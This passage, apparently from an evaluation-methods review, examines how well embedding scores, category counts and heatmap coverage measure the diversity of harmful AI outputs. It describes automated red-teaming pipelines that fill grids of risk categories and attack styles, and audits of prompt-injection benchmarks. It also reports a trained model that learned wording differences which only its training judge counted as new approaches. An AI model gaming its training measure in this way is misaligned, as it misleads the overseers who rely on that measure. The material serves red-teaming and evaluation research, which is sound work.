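On the simulated data, six scores, including mean pairwise distance, the Vendi score of order 1, DCScore and graph entropy, averaged at least 0.9 on every component and varied little between repetitions. On the Wikipedia sentences, no score met that standard. The best score in each family averaged 0.88 (graph entropy), 0.85 (cluster inertia), 0.82 (nearest-neighbour distance) and 0.77 (Vendi score) over the three components. The worst-performing score was the area of the smallest convex shape around the embeddings, computed after reducing them to two dimensions.

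On real text, the average correlation for mean pairwise distance, the score in the fraud example, fell by about half. The formula is the same in both tiers, so the drop must come from the labels, from how real sentences are distributed in the embedding space, or from both. Su and colleagues recommend against using this score.

Even 0.88 is less reassuring than it looks, because it is equivalent to slightly more than one swap between neighbouring sets in every sequence, even though neighbouring sets in the variety sequence differ by ten topics. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model produces five kinds of fraud or six needs a finer distinction, even in relative terms, and has far fewer than 10,000 texts.

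No score did best on all three components. The researchers suggest nearest-neighbour distance or minimum-spanning-tree dispersion for variety, graph entropy for balance, and minimum-spanning-tree dispersion for disparity, which the scores captured least well. When no particular component is of interest, they suggest graph entropy and then the Vendi score. The advice on variety probably depends on the sets being the same size. When the total is fixed, adding topics leaves fewer sentences on each one, so a sentence's nearest neighbour tends to be further away, as in any smaller sample.

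One of the researchers checked 750 of the benchmark's sentences and found that 17.9% did not fit their topic. For example, a sentence about where an engineer had studied was labeled "Prisons" because he invented a metal detector used in prisons. The error rate did not rise or fall consistently along the sequences, so the researchers don't expect the errors to change the order of the sets. The number of subject areas is also an imperfect measure of disparity, since "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" come from different areas but are close in meaning.

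All the sentences had between 100 and 300 characters, so the results may not hold for longer texts. Each score used a single setting. For DCScore, this was a temperature of 1, which leaves its values close together. The benchmark checks only the order of the sets, so it doesn't show whether the difference between 0.40 and 0.30 is large.

### How much the encoder matters

Su and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test with two larger encoders that also represent meaning, Qwen3 and E5. The broad findings held, but individual scores changed considerably. Mean pairwise distance tracked variety and balance poorly with MiniLM but reasonably well with Qwen3. With E5, it tracked balance closely but variety poorly. Graph entropy's correlation with disparity was 0.80 using MiniLM and 0.50 using Qwen3. An evaluator therefore can't expect the benchmark's best formula to be as accurate with a different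 encoder.

Scores can differ much more between encoders that represent different properties of a text. *emb-diversity* (2026), which describes a software package from the same group, compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The mean distances were 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models with an encoder for meaning, but 0.348 and 0.089 with an encoder for style. Both results can be right, because the models may have covered the same subjects in a narrower range of styles. But reporting only that the human essays were nearly four times as diverse would probably lead readers to think the difference was in content.

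There is also evidence that the choice of encoder sometimes matters little. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) used the Vendi score to rank several methods for generating ideas with language models, then recomputed the ranking with other encoders, five in all. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the original. The same method came first every time, and another stayed at or near the bottom.

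These findings are compatible because a ranking of methods that differ a lot can stay the same when the encoder changes, even if finer comparisons don't. All five encoders were general-purpose models of meaning, so their agreement rules out a quirk of one encoder but not a shared weakness. It seems sensible to choose an encoder before looking at the scores and to repeat the analysis with a second one.

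### Comparisons with judges and human raters

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared ratings by a language-model judge with embedding scores and n-gram scores for five methods of creative generation. The three kinds of score led to the same conclusions about which methods gave more diverse outputs, but agreed less about individual sets of ten responses. The n-gram scores were already close to their maximum for sets the judge rated 2 or 3 out of 5, while embedding distance kept rising up to a rating of 5. An evaluator with only n-gram scores would therefore have trouble separating moderately varied sets from highly varied ones.

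Other tests use human judgements. In 2021, Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant published collections of text sets with human-grounded labels for high or low diversity, which researchers still use to compare scores. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) used them to test a new score based on how much each text surprises a language model that has already read the others. The new score trailed a plain sentence-embedding score by 3.7% to 21.0% in accuracy, depending on the task. This gives some support to embedding scores, but one of the collections puts surprise-based scores at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to diversity. Its low-diversity sets paraphrase dramatic endings, which surprise a language model more than typical high-diversity texts do.

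Human ratings can also mix diversity with quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated each set of five stories. Their ranking of three training methods was closer to the ranking from the paper's own diversity measure than to the one from cosine distance. But one method did relatively worse with the raters than on the paper's measure, possibly because people hesitate to call a set of poor stories diverse. Raters of harmful texts might similarly confuse how varied the texts are with how competent or alarming they seem.

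### Different methods and different wordings

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on a harder task. They collected correct solutions to mathematical problems and asked which ones used the same approach. Two solutions counted as different approaches if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different point of view, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. Differences in notation, layout and level of detail didn't count.

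Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees labelled 80 pairs of solutions to 20 problems, with two annotators for each pair. The two annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% for algebra but 67% for geometry and for counting and probability. So even in mathematics, whether two methods are different is partly a matter of opinion.

The researchers then compared the labels with two common scores, cosine distance and a distance based on two-word sequences. Both sometimes gave large distances to solutions with the same approach and small distances to solutions with different approaches. One reason is that correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, because they restate the conditions, use the same setup and present the answer in the same way. The median overlap in words was 61.2%, and both scores did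 worse on problems with more overlap.

Paraphrasing causes the opposite error. Lee and colleagues paraphrased solutions, keeping the approach and changing only local wording or notation, for instance by rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. These changes pushed solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

To work on a larger scale, the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.2, group solutions by approach. It matched 85% of the human labels and contradicted the annotators on only 2 of the 64 pairs they had agreed on. The researchers used it on 469 problems with at least three workable approaches. For each comparison, they drew two sets of four solutions, one with one more approach than the other, and checked whether a score ranked the set with more approaches higher. They tested five scores, including Self-BLEU and two designed for mathematics.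 The scores did well at telling sets with one approach from sets with two, but much worse at telling two from three or three from four. The pattern was the same with other encoders and with a harder collection of problems.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. Four solutions form six pairs. Going from one approach to two changes four of those pairs from matching to differing, while going from two to three, or from three to four, changes only one. In a score that averages over pairs, each of the later steps therefore produces a quarter of the signal, with the same noise from wording. But the distances also often failed in comparisons of single pairs, where this problem doesn't arise. Cosine distance did worst for all three models that wrote the solutions.

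The distinction between approaches also matters for accuracy, which suggests that it isn't arbitrary. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved each problem sixteen times, and the researchers took the most common answer. That answer was right 65.2% of the time when all sixteen solutions followed one approach and 71.6% when they followed four.

### When a diversity score becomes a training target

A model trained to raise a diversity score may learn to reword its outputs if rewording raises the score. Lee and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning on math problems. Rewarding a model only for correct answers tends to make its solutions more alike, so some training methods add a reward for diversity. The researchers trained a small model in several ways and had GPT-5.2 count the different approaches in its solutions.

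| Reward during training | Average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|
| No training | 2.30 |
| Correct answers only | 1.79 |
| Correct answers and distance between embeddings | 1.85 |
| Correct answers and low word overlap | 1.52 |
| Correct answers and distinct equations | 1.88 |
| Correct answers and approaches found by a judge (three versions) | 1.43 to 1.50 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than the untrained one. The embedding and equation rewards did slightly better than rewarding correct answers alone, but the differences are probably noise. When the researchers repeated the training three times, the averages with a reward for embedding distance, word overlap or equations ranged from 1.61 to 1.75, compared with 1.71 when they rewarded only correct answers.

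Textual diversity rose as intended under the word-overlap reward between steps 25 and 100 of training. But 80.6% of that increase came from greater variation among solutions that used the same approach, so the model was mostly writing up the same methods in more ways.

The last row of the table shows an attempt to reward different approaches directly. During training, a second language model, Qwen3.5, grouped the correct solutions to each problem by approach, and solutions in smaller groups received a higher reward. In the version that the researchers followed most closely, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to Qwen3.5 and by 38% according to GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen3.5 before training and fewer afterwards. The trained model had apparently learned to produce differences that only Qwen3.5 treated as new approaches. The experiment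 covers one small model, so the effect may be weaker or stronger elsewhere.

The same thing could happen in automated red teaming, where some systems reward diversity or select for it. A high score on the measure that a system optimised is weak evidence that its outputs are varied. Scoring the outputs with a different measure, or having someone label a sample by hand, would give better evidence.

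### Two proposed improvements

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, propose a score based on how groups of texts join up as the distance allowed between neighbours increases. The basic version starts from the same shortest set of links as minimum-spanning-tree dispersion:

PLDiv = ¼ × sum of the squared lengths of the links

An exact copy adds nothing to PLDiv because its link has length 0. With cosine distance, fraud model A's two repeated texts score 0.16 and model B's 100 different texts score 2.23, so PLDiv avoids the error that mean distance produces. But PLDiv does not reflect how often each text is repeated, so the small sets A and B both score 0.25 although B is more lopsided.

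Ba and colleagues compared PLDiv with human ratings from Tevet and Berant's data. PLDiv matched the ratings well on two tasks but poorly on a third, story completion, where 118 of 203 sets contained exact duplicates. People rated those sets lower, but PLDiv does not account for repetition. On the 85 story sets without duplicates, its correlation with the ratings was between 0.55 and 0.63 depending on the encoder, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for the Vendi score. This lead is small, and the researchers chose the subset afterwards. Even a correlation of 0.63 leaves about 60% of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

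In another test, researchers replaced up to 75% of a set of 400 instructions with close neighbours of the remaining ones. PLDiv tracked the share of original instructions better than the other scores. However, the researchers used embeddings to choose the neighbours, so the test mainly confirms that the score responds to the distances it is computed from. PLDiv also fell by only 20% when three quarters of the instructions were replaced, so its value can't be read as the share of distinct material.

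The test most relevant to harmful outputs used 90 pairs of solutions to the same problems. The researchers gradually replaced the steps of one solution with paraphrases of the steps in the other, so the approaches converged while the wording stayed different. Word-based scores accounted for at most 11% of the variation in how much of the solution they had replaced. Basic PLDiv accounted for 21%, the Vendi score for 32%, and a second version of PLDiv, based on loops in the data, for 56%.

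The loop version had an advantage here because two solutions that start from the same question and end at the same answer form a loop, which narrows as their steps become more alike. A collection of fraud texts has no such structure unless someone first divides each text into steps and aligns the steps across texts.

*Contextual Diversity Measure (CDM) for Controllable Story Generation in Large Language Models* (Susilo, Suominen and Haslum, 2026) addresses texts that tell the same underlying story in different settings. One example pairs fieldwork in a country that has become a conflict zone with market research in a region that has become an economic hotspot. CDM compares the phrases that fill each role in the story and averages the differences.

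The test data consist of 218 reference texts, each with one version in a similar setting and one in a distant setting. A score succeeds if it rates the distant version as more different from the reference text. People curated only 8 of the 218 examples, and language models wrote the other 210. On those 210, the best version of CDM was right 91.9% of the time and ordinary sentence similarity 91.0%, a difference of two examples. With the three other encoders tested, CDM did worse than sentence similarity.

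Susilo and colleagues also report up to 5.5 times more "discriminative power", the total gap between the scores of distant and similar versions. But CDM multiplies its raw values by an adjustable factor and then passes them through an S-shaped curve, which can widen the gap without making the ranking more accurate. CDM scores also rise when the setting changes, so a fake invoice to a hospital and the same invoice to a law firm would probably count as diverse, although most taxonomies would treat them as one kind of fraud.

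### How far this evidence carries to harmful outputs

Wikipedia topics are probably easier to tell apart than the categories of a risk domain. Su and colleagues deliberately chose subject areas and topics whose names were far apart in embedding space, whereas phishing and spam share much of their vocabulary and form. A score that distinguishes the Wikipedia topics poorly is unlikely to distinguish categories of fraud any better.

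A good score should distinguish a model that writes only phishing messages from one that writes texts in all six fraud categories, since the scores did well on coarse contrasts in both mathematics and Wikipedia. If two output sets are equal in size, their texts are similar in length, and two encoders agree, a large gap in graph entropy or the Vendi score is reasonable evidence that one set includes more subjects.

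The results from mathematics are a better guide when all the texts answer the same request, because such texts repeat the terms of the request, much as solutions to one problem restate its conditions. A difference in scores could then easily come from wording rather than methods. To claim that one model describes more methods within a category, the evaluator needs labels from experts in the field, or from a language-model judge that she has checked against experts' labels.

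Diversity may be harder to measure in harmful outputs than in mathematics. Lee and colleagues chose mathematics partly because the line between form and approach is relatively clear there, and annotators still disagreed on a fifth of the pairs. They also kept only correct solutions, whereas a set of harmful outputs can include confused or unworkable texts, which may lie far from the rest and raise the score. Ba and colleagues also warn that a mismatch between the encoder and the subject matter can distort their score, which is a concern for specialised material such as cyber offence.

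The evaluator can test a score on her own material before relying on it. If some of her fraud texts have category labels, she can build sets of equal size from two, four and six categories and check whether the score rises with the number of categories. She can then replace half of the texts in the two-category set with paraphrases of the other half. This removes distinct content without adding any, so the score should fall. If it stays the same or rises, it is probably measuring wording.

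## Heatmaps and category counts

Sorting outputs into the categories of a taxonomy shows which kinds of harm they contain, which an embedding score does not. An evaluator can then count the categories, measure how evenly the outputs fall across them, and draw a heatmap, a table that uses colour to show the value in each cell. A heatmap is easier to read than a Vendi score, but readers can easily mistake one with no empty cells for a fully explored risk domain.

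### Three pictures with the same name

Researchers use the word "heatmap" for at least three different pictures.

| Picture | Rows and columns | Value in each cell | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity matrix | The same outputs on both sides | Similarity of two outputs | Copies and clusters |
| Score table | Models and risk categories | Usually an attack success rate | Where each model fails most often |
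| Grid of successes | Risk categories and styles of attack | Whether, or how fully, an attack succeeded | Which combinations testers have reached |

A similarity heatmap shows the table K from the Vendi calculation in colour. Fraud model A produced fifty copies each of two texts, so its heatmap would show two solid squares if the evaluator grouped the copies together. In random order, the same data would look like noise. The heatmap includes only the outputs she collected, so it can't show that a kind of fraud is missing.

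In a score table, a dark column marks a category in which most models fail. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), for example, tabulates attack success rates across safety domains. Attack success rates don't show how varied the failures are, and they depend on the test used for each column. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. The benchmarks ranked the models in almost unrelated orders, with an agreement of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmarks spanned three categories of risk, so some of this disagreement may reflect real differences in how safe each model is across categories. Even so, a model's colour in a column might change if a different benchmark were used.

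Grids of successes are the usual basis for claims of coverage, so most of what follows is about them.

A two-dimensional map of embeddings can look like a heatmap, especially if software shades the crowded areas. But reducing several hundred dimensions to two distorts distances and usually leaves the axes without a clear meaning, so a blank area doesn't correspond to a harm that the evaluator could name and look for. The area the points cover also ranked last among the diversity scores in tests by Su and colleagues. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) has a more informative map. Each axis is a named property of the prompt, which a language model scores from 0 to 1, so every blank cell has a description.

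### How a program fills a grid

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, brought the grid into automated red teaming. They adapted quality-diversity search, which looks for a good solution of every kind instead of the single best one. Their starting point was MAP-Elites, a 2015 algorithm that keeps the best solution found so far in each cell of a grid. The grid and its contents are known as the archive. In their main experiment, the process worked as follows:

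1. The researchers choose ten risk categories and ten attack styles, which make a grid of 100 cells.
2. The program picks a prompt from the archive and, separately, a cell to aim for. It favours cells where earlier results were weak.
3. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the category and style of that cell.
4. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the old one, which happened to about 24% of them.
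5. The model under test answers the new prompt.
6. If the cell is empty, the new prompt goes in. Otherwise, another language model compares the new answer with the one that the cell's current prompt drew, and the prompt with the more unsafe answer keeps the cell.

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the 100 prompts successful against two small Llama models and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

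The archive sorts prompts, so a full grid is evidence of varied requests, but the answers could still be much alike. Under step 6, a prompt can also occupy a cell without succeeding, because an empty cell accepts the first prompt that falls in it.

### What counts as a filled cell

Coverage of a grid is a simple share:

coverage = number of filled cells ÷ total number of cells

A cell can be "filled" in two senses, which Shihab and Afrin (2026) separate in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. Visitation coverage is the share of cells where the search tried at least one candidate, and exploit coverage is the share where it found a real failure. The paper studies models that score reasoning steps, but the distinction applies to any grid.

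Results from Munshi and colleagues show how much the two can differ. Their grid has 625 cells, and they count a cell as harmful if its best prompt scored above 0.5 on a harm scale from 0 to 1.

| Model under test | Cells visited | Harmful cells | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63.0%) | 370 (59.2%) | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36.3%) | 146 (23.4%) | 165.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72.3%) | 0 | 213.2 |

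GPT-5-Mini has the highest coverage when every visited cell counts, but none of its cells are harmful. It also has a higher QD-score, a standard measure that adds up the scores of all visited cells, than GPT-OSS-20B, because many middling scores outweigh fewer high ones. (The paper's text calls GPT-5-Mini's QD-score the lowest of the three, but its table contradicts this.) Counting harmful cells instead of visited cells can also reverse a comparison of methods. On GPT-OSS-20B, an older attack method, PAIR, visited 63.2% of the cells, far more than the grid search, but found only 73 harmful cells, half as many as the grid search.

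A yes-or-no threshold still treats a partial success like a complete one. *T-MAP* (2026) tests agents on an 8 × 8 grid with four grades: the agent refused, its actions ended in an error, it completed part of the harmful task, or it completed all of it. In one environment, a web browser, a standard evolutionary search got the agent past refusal in 38 of the 64 cells but got it to complete the whole task in only two. Coverage for the same run is 59% or 3%, depending on which grade counts as success.

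Full successes in different cells may be the same failure. The paper's own method fully succeeded in an average of 37 cells per environment, but these contained only about 22 distinct action sequences. The researchers caution that archive coverage is "not a definitive measure of true diversity" and report the number of distinct action sequences alongside it. An evaluator of harmful texts could similarly count near-copies across cells.

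### Measuring how evenly outputs fall across categories

Coverage ignores how many outputs each category contains. Two common measures take this into account. If pₖ is the share of outputs in category k and C is the number of categories in the taxonomy, they are:

Gini-Simpson index = 1 − Σ pₖ²

normalised Shannon entropy = (−Σ pₖ ln pₖ) ÷ ln C

The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two outputs drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different categories. With C categories, its maximum is 1 − 1/C, which is 0.83 for the six fraud categories. It nearly equals the mean pairwise distance when outputs in the same category are 0 apart and all others are 1 apart, so it also levels off as the number of categories grows. The normalised entropy is 0 when all outputs are in one category and 1 when they are spread equally over all C.

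The table applies both measures to the imaginary sets K, L, M and N of 100 fraud texts.

| Output set | Coverage | Gini-Simpson | Entropy ÷ ln 6 | Entropy ÷ ln (categories present) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (25, 25, 25, 25) | 67% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| L (85, 5, 5, 5) | 67% | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| M and N (50, 50) | 33% | 0.50 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

L covers twice as many categories as M but scores lower on both measures, because 85 of its texts are phishing messages. M and N get the same values, although N's two categories are less alike than M's. Category measures treat all categories as equally different, so they don't capture disparity.

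The last column shows a common mistake in normalising entropy. Ecologists call normalised entropy Pielou's evenness, and *Measuring Diversity of Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (2020) describes it as entropy with richness, the number of species, taken out. If the evaluator divides by the logarithm of the number of categories she found, M scores 1.00 despite missing four of the six. She needs to divide by the logarithm of the number of categories in the full taxonomy and to state that number.

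*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting both measures because entropy responds more to rare categories and the Gini-Simpson index more to common ones. The paper uses both to assess a system that searches for prompt-injection vulnerabilities. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Across four attacker models, normalised entropy over injection methods ranged only from 0.77 to 0.79, but entropy over the harmful consequences ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. An evaluator who measured only the variety of methods would have missed that one attacker kept causing the same few kinds of harm.

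### How the size of the cells changes coverage

Suppose the evaluator has six successful outputs and sorts them into four fraud categories and three styles.

| | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | filled | filled | |
| Spam | filled | | |
| Market manipulation | | filled | filled |
| Academic dishonesty | | | filled |

The six outputs fill six of the twelve cells, so coverage is 50%. Merging the three styles into one leaves four cells, and the same six outputs fill all of them, so coverage is 100%. Splitting each style in two instead gives 24 cells, and the same outputs fill six of them, so coverage is 25%.

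For their cybersecurity experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues used a grid of ten categories of attack tactic by ten ranges of prompt length, and an automated classifier judged all 100 cells successful. Those cells cover only ten categories of tactic, because the other factor of ten comes from varying the prompt length.

The right cell size depends on the purpose. Large cells hide gaps, while small ones make coverage depend heavily on the number of attempts, since six outputs can fill at most six cells. A comparison between two models is fair if the evaluator fixes the grid before seeing the results and makes the same number of attempts on each model. A coverage figure from an 8 × 8 grid can't be compared with one from a 25 × 25 grid.

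### Why a full grid may mean less than it seems

The archive in *Rainbow Teaming* keeps one prompt per cell, so a cell the search filled once looks the same as one it could have filled a hundred times. In *RainbowPlus*, Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) instead kept every prompt whose estimated chance of drawing an unsafe answer exceeded 0.6. Against one model, this gave them about 10,400 prompts instead of 100. They report a word-overlap diversity of about 0.84, similar to that of the older method, but they computed it on a version with one prompt per cell, so it doesn't show how varied the 10,400 prompts are. Reporting the number of successes and attempts in each cell would help readers judge how reliable each result is.

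Human experts reviewed the cybersecurity prompts that the classifier had rated 100% successful and accepted 80% to 94% of them, depending on the model under test. If each prompt stands for one cell, 6% to 20% of the cells in a seemingly full grid should have been blank.

Plotting software often assigns the lightest colour to the lowest value in the data and the darkest to the highest. A model with success rates between 1% and 4% then looks just like one with rates between 20% and 80%. The harm scores for GPT-5-Mini in *Manifold of Failure* mostly lie between 0.39 and 0.50, so with colours rescaled this way its map would seem to have dangerous regions even though no cell crosses the threshold. These colours show rank within one model. Comparing amounts across models requires a fixed scale, such as 0 to 100%, and preferably a number in each cell.

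A harm that isn't in the taxonomy, such as insurance fraud, has no cell in the heatmap. The evaluator must either put outputs about it in another category or drop them, and coverage can reach 100% either way. Samvelyan and colleagues list their method's fixed, predefined categories as a limitation. An "other" category helps a little, because many outputs in it suggest that the taxonomy is incomplete, but it can't reveal harms that the testers never elicited.

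**Labelling errors.** Coverage is unusually sensitive to labelling errors because a single wrong label can fill a cell. Suppose a model produces 1,000 phishing messages and nothing else, and a classifier labels 99% of them correctly. If the ten errors fall at random among the other five categories, they will fill between four and five of them on average, and coverage will rise from 17% to about 91%. The normalised entropy will be only about 0.04, so a set with high coverage and very low entropy should be checked by hand. A larger sample makes the problem worse because it contains more errors at the same error rate. The evaluator could also require several outputs before counting a cell as filled.

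In *Rainbow Teaming*, the program chooses the cell before the language model writes the prompt, and the prompt keeps that label. The researchers did this to avoid relying on a classifier, which can be inaccurate, and to stop the language model from neglecting whole categories. Both are good reasons when the aim is to find failures, but the resulting coverage is circular because it mostly confirms that the program worked through its list. The same happens if an evaluator asks a model for texts in each of six fraud categories and then reports that the texts cover six categories.

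Samvelyan and colleagues checked the risk labels with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, which judged that about 95% of the answers from one of the Llama models violated the risk category of their cell. This is fair evidence that the risk labels fit the answers, but the check didn't cover the attack styles. Correct labels can also hide repetition. In another experiment, they removed the filter that discards near-copies in step 4, and the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search was reusing effective prompts in many cells. A map of filled cells would still have looked slightly better than before. More independent evidence of coverage would come from people who label the outputs without knowing the target category, ideally with a taxonomy that wasn't used to generate them.

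High coverage is also a poor guide to the severity of the worst remaining problem. Shihab and Afrin simulated a grid of 576 cells, gave each a known severity of up to 1, and marked cells as repaired once a search had reached them. The worst remaining severity was 0.95 with 55% of the cells repaired, still 0.95 with 82%, and 0.62 with 96%. They also proved that the covered share alone cannot guarantee anything about the worst cell, because even a single missed cell may be the worst one. Such a guarantee would require knowing how far any possible case can lie from a tested one and how quickly severity can change over that distance. Nobody has those numbers for harmful texts.

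### Two audits of benchmark coverage

Two audits from 2026 apply the same kind of counting to test cases in published security benchmarks rather than to model outputs. They show how much of a grid well-known benchmarks leave empty.

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, collected 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 papers and built a grid of four targets by six types of technique. The targets are safety training, control of the system and its tools, private information, and the availability of the service. They placed three major benchmarks on the grid: HarmBench, which tests whether models produce harmful text, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test prompt injection against agents. Together the three cover at most six of the 24 cells (25%), or four (17%) if the two partly covered cells are excluded. None of the three tests attacks on availability, and adding three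 more benchmarks filled no new cells.

In the paper's table, the two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover the same two cells, so they duplicate each other at this level of detail. The paper nevertheless describes its three benchmarks as having no overlapping cells. That is true only of HarmBench, which tests for harmful text and shares no cells with the other two.

The size of the gap depends on what is counted. The researchers also divided the attacks into 507 fine-grained types, and about 80% of these are in cells that the benchmarks cover. They prefer the 25% figure, which counts cells, because the number of types in a cell reflects how much researchers have studied it, not how dangerous it is. That is a reasonable objection, but counting cells arbitrarily assumes that all cells matter equally. They also argue that their finding doesn't depend on the resolution of the grid.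 The availability row does stay empty however the techniques are merged, but the percentage changes a lot. Merging all six techniques raises it to 75%, because the benchmarks cover three of the four targets. Since the percentages vary this much, the list of empty cells is more useful than any of them.

The labels are also uncertain. When a second language model reclassified 200 of the attacks, it assigned 80.5% of them to the same cell. The cell for stealing private information through prompt injection contains none of the 507 attack types, yet two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test it. The researchers classified attack types and benchmarks by somewhat different procedures, which probably explains the mismatch.

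In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) examined nine prompt-injection benchmarks, describing each attack by nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether the user can see the injected text and whether the attack is meant to change the agent's lasting memory. They found that a benchmark's size is a poor guide to its coverage. One benchmark has 208,095 distinct attack samples from only four scenarios. Most of the benchmarks concentrate on the same attack profile.

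Nine properties with two values each give 512 possible profiles, too many to test one by one, so Chang and colleagues looked at pairs. Each of the 36 pairs of properties has four combinations of values, for a total of 144. The nine benchmarks together miss 19 of these (13%). They miss 15 (42%) of the 36 combinations in which both properties have their less common value.

Counting pairs matters because a collection can include every value of every property and still leave out many combinations. Chang and colleagues also classified six documented attacks on real products. Together, the six include both values of all nine properties, so counting properties separately would give 100% coverage, but they contain only 108 of the 144 pairs, or 75%. Similarly, a set of fraud texts might include every category and every type of victim but no market manipulation text aimed at a company.

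To test whether narrow coverage has practical consequences, the researchers took 40 AgentDojo cases on which a recent model had resisted every attack and generated a variant of each with three specified properties. The model failed on seven of the variants (17.5%). The sample is small, and because the model had a perfect score on the original cases, its results could only stay the same or get worse. Still, the seven failures show that a model can resist all the original attacks and fail on some that have a different combination of properties.

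## When embedding diversity and category coverage disagree

A set of texts can get a high embedding diversity score even when nearly all of them fall into one category, and the reverse also happens. Most of the evidence comes from automated red teaming, where researchers often compute both measures. They usually score the prompts that one language model writes to attack another, not the harmful answers, so the evidence applies only indirectly to sets of outputs.

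### High distance within one category

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles et al., 2025) compares several ways of training a small language model to write attack prompts. One adds a bonus for prompts whose embeddings differ from those of earlier prompts. Another, GFlowNet, is designed to sample many kinds of successful prompt rather than only the most successful kind. Both scored relatively high on cosine distance, but the six prompts that the paper prints from the bonus method all fall in the harm category of non-violent crimes, and the six from GFlowNet all fall in the privacy category.

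Six examples prove little, so the researchers defined a score for whole sets, called categorical distance. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 assigns each prompt to one of 11 harm categories or labels it non-toxic. The prompt then becomes a list of 12 numbers, with a 1 in the position of its category and 0 everywhere else. The cosine distance between two such lists is 0 if the prompts share a category and 1 if they don't. Categorical distance is the average over all pairs, which is simply the share of pairs from different categories. If nₖ is the number of prompts in category k and n is the total, then:

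categorical distance = 1 − Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1))

This equals the Gini-Simpson index multiplied by n/(n − 1), so the two are almost the same for large sets. The bonus method and GFlowNet both did poorly on this measure.

The score has two weaknesses. First, it counts "non-toxic" as a category, so a set of 50 privacy prompts and 50 harmless ones scores 0.51, while 100 harmful privacy prompts score 0. Yun and colleagues plot the score against the share of prompts that draw toxic answers, which would expose a set padded with harmless prompts. The second weakness is harder to spot. Llama Guard's list groups fraud, theft, drug crime and hacking under non-violent crimes, so a set that mixed all four would also score 0.

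*RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measures the diversity of successful prompts at three levels. The word-level score uses Self-BLEU, and the sentence-level score is the nearest-neighbour distance between embeddings. The topic-level score applies the same distance formula to embeddings from LLaMA-Guard-3-1B, a safety classifier that takes the prompt and the answer together as input. Because the classifier is designed to recognise types of harm, its embeddings should depend less on wording.

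The table shows three methods used to attack GPT-4o. RFT rewards only attack success, CALM adds a reward for exploring new words, and RedTopic, the paper's own method, adds a reward for topic-level diversity.

| Method | Success rate | Word level | Sentence level | Topic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 37.7% | 0.146 | 0.281 | 0.021 |
| CALM | 82.7% | 0.209 | 0.460 | 0.011 |
| RedTopic | 23.6% | 0.219 | 0.516 | 0.139 |

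CALM's prompts kept returning to one theme, but its diversity score is only 4% below RedTopic's at the word level and 11% below at the sentence level. At the topic level, RedTopic's score is 13 times CALM's. CALM also scores higher than RFT on word and sentence diversity but lower on topic diversity.

The factor of 13 probably overstates the real difference, because RedTopic's training rewarded the score in the last column. CALM also had about 3.5 times as many successes, and nearest-neighbour distance tends to fall as a set grows. RedTopic's lead over comparable methods was about 21% when diversity was measured as the entropy of successes over a 12-category taxonomy.

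Ding and colleagues provide better evidence by using sets whose make-up they knew in advance. Three sets used one template for many harmful topics, and three used many templates for one topic. A good measure of topic diversity should give the first three sets higher scores.

| Score | One template, many topics | Many templates, one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Word level | 0.01–0.04 | 0.03–0.09 |
| Sentence level | 0.21–0.27 | 0.26–0.50 |
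| Topic level, LLaMA-Guard | 0.11–0.15 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Topic level, DuoGuard | 0.11–0.15 | 0.10–0.17 |
| Topic level, Qwen3Guard | 0.12–0.26 | 0.14–0.19 |

The sentence-level score rated two of the single-topic sets about twice as high as the sets with many topics. LLaMA-Guard correctly separated the single-topic sets from the many-topic sets across all six, but the other two safety classifiers did not. The researchers chose LLaMA-Guard partly because of this result, so it may perform worse on new material. Evaluators who replace a general encoder with a safety classifier still need to test the classifier on their own sets.

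*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* also argues that distance between embeddings does not necessarily mean variety in risk categories or attack styles. Its method trains attacking models to fill a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 styles, and these models filled 96% to 98% of the 154 cells on three target models. GFlowNet, which had the second-highest QD-score, filled 74% to 80%. On one target, both methods had an average toxicity score of about 0.7 per filled cell, so the new method's QD-score lead there came from filling more cells.

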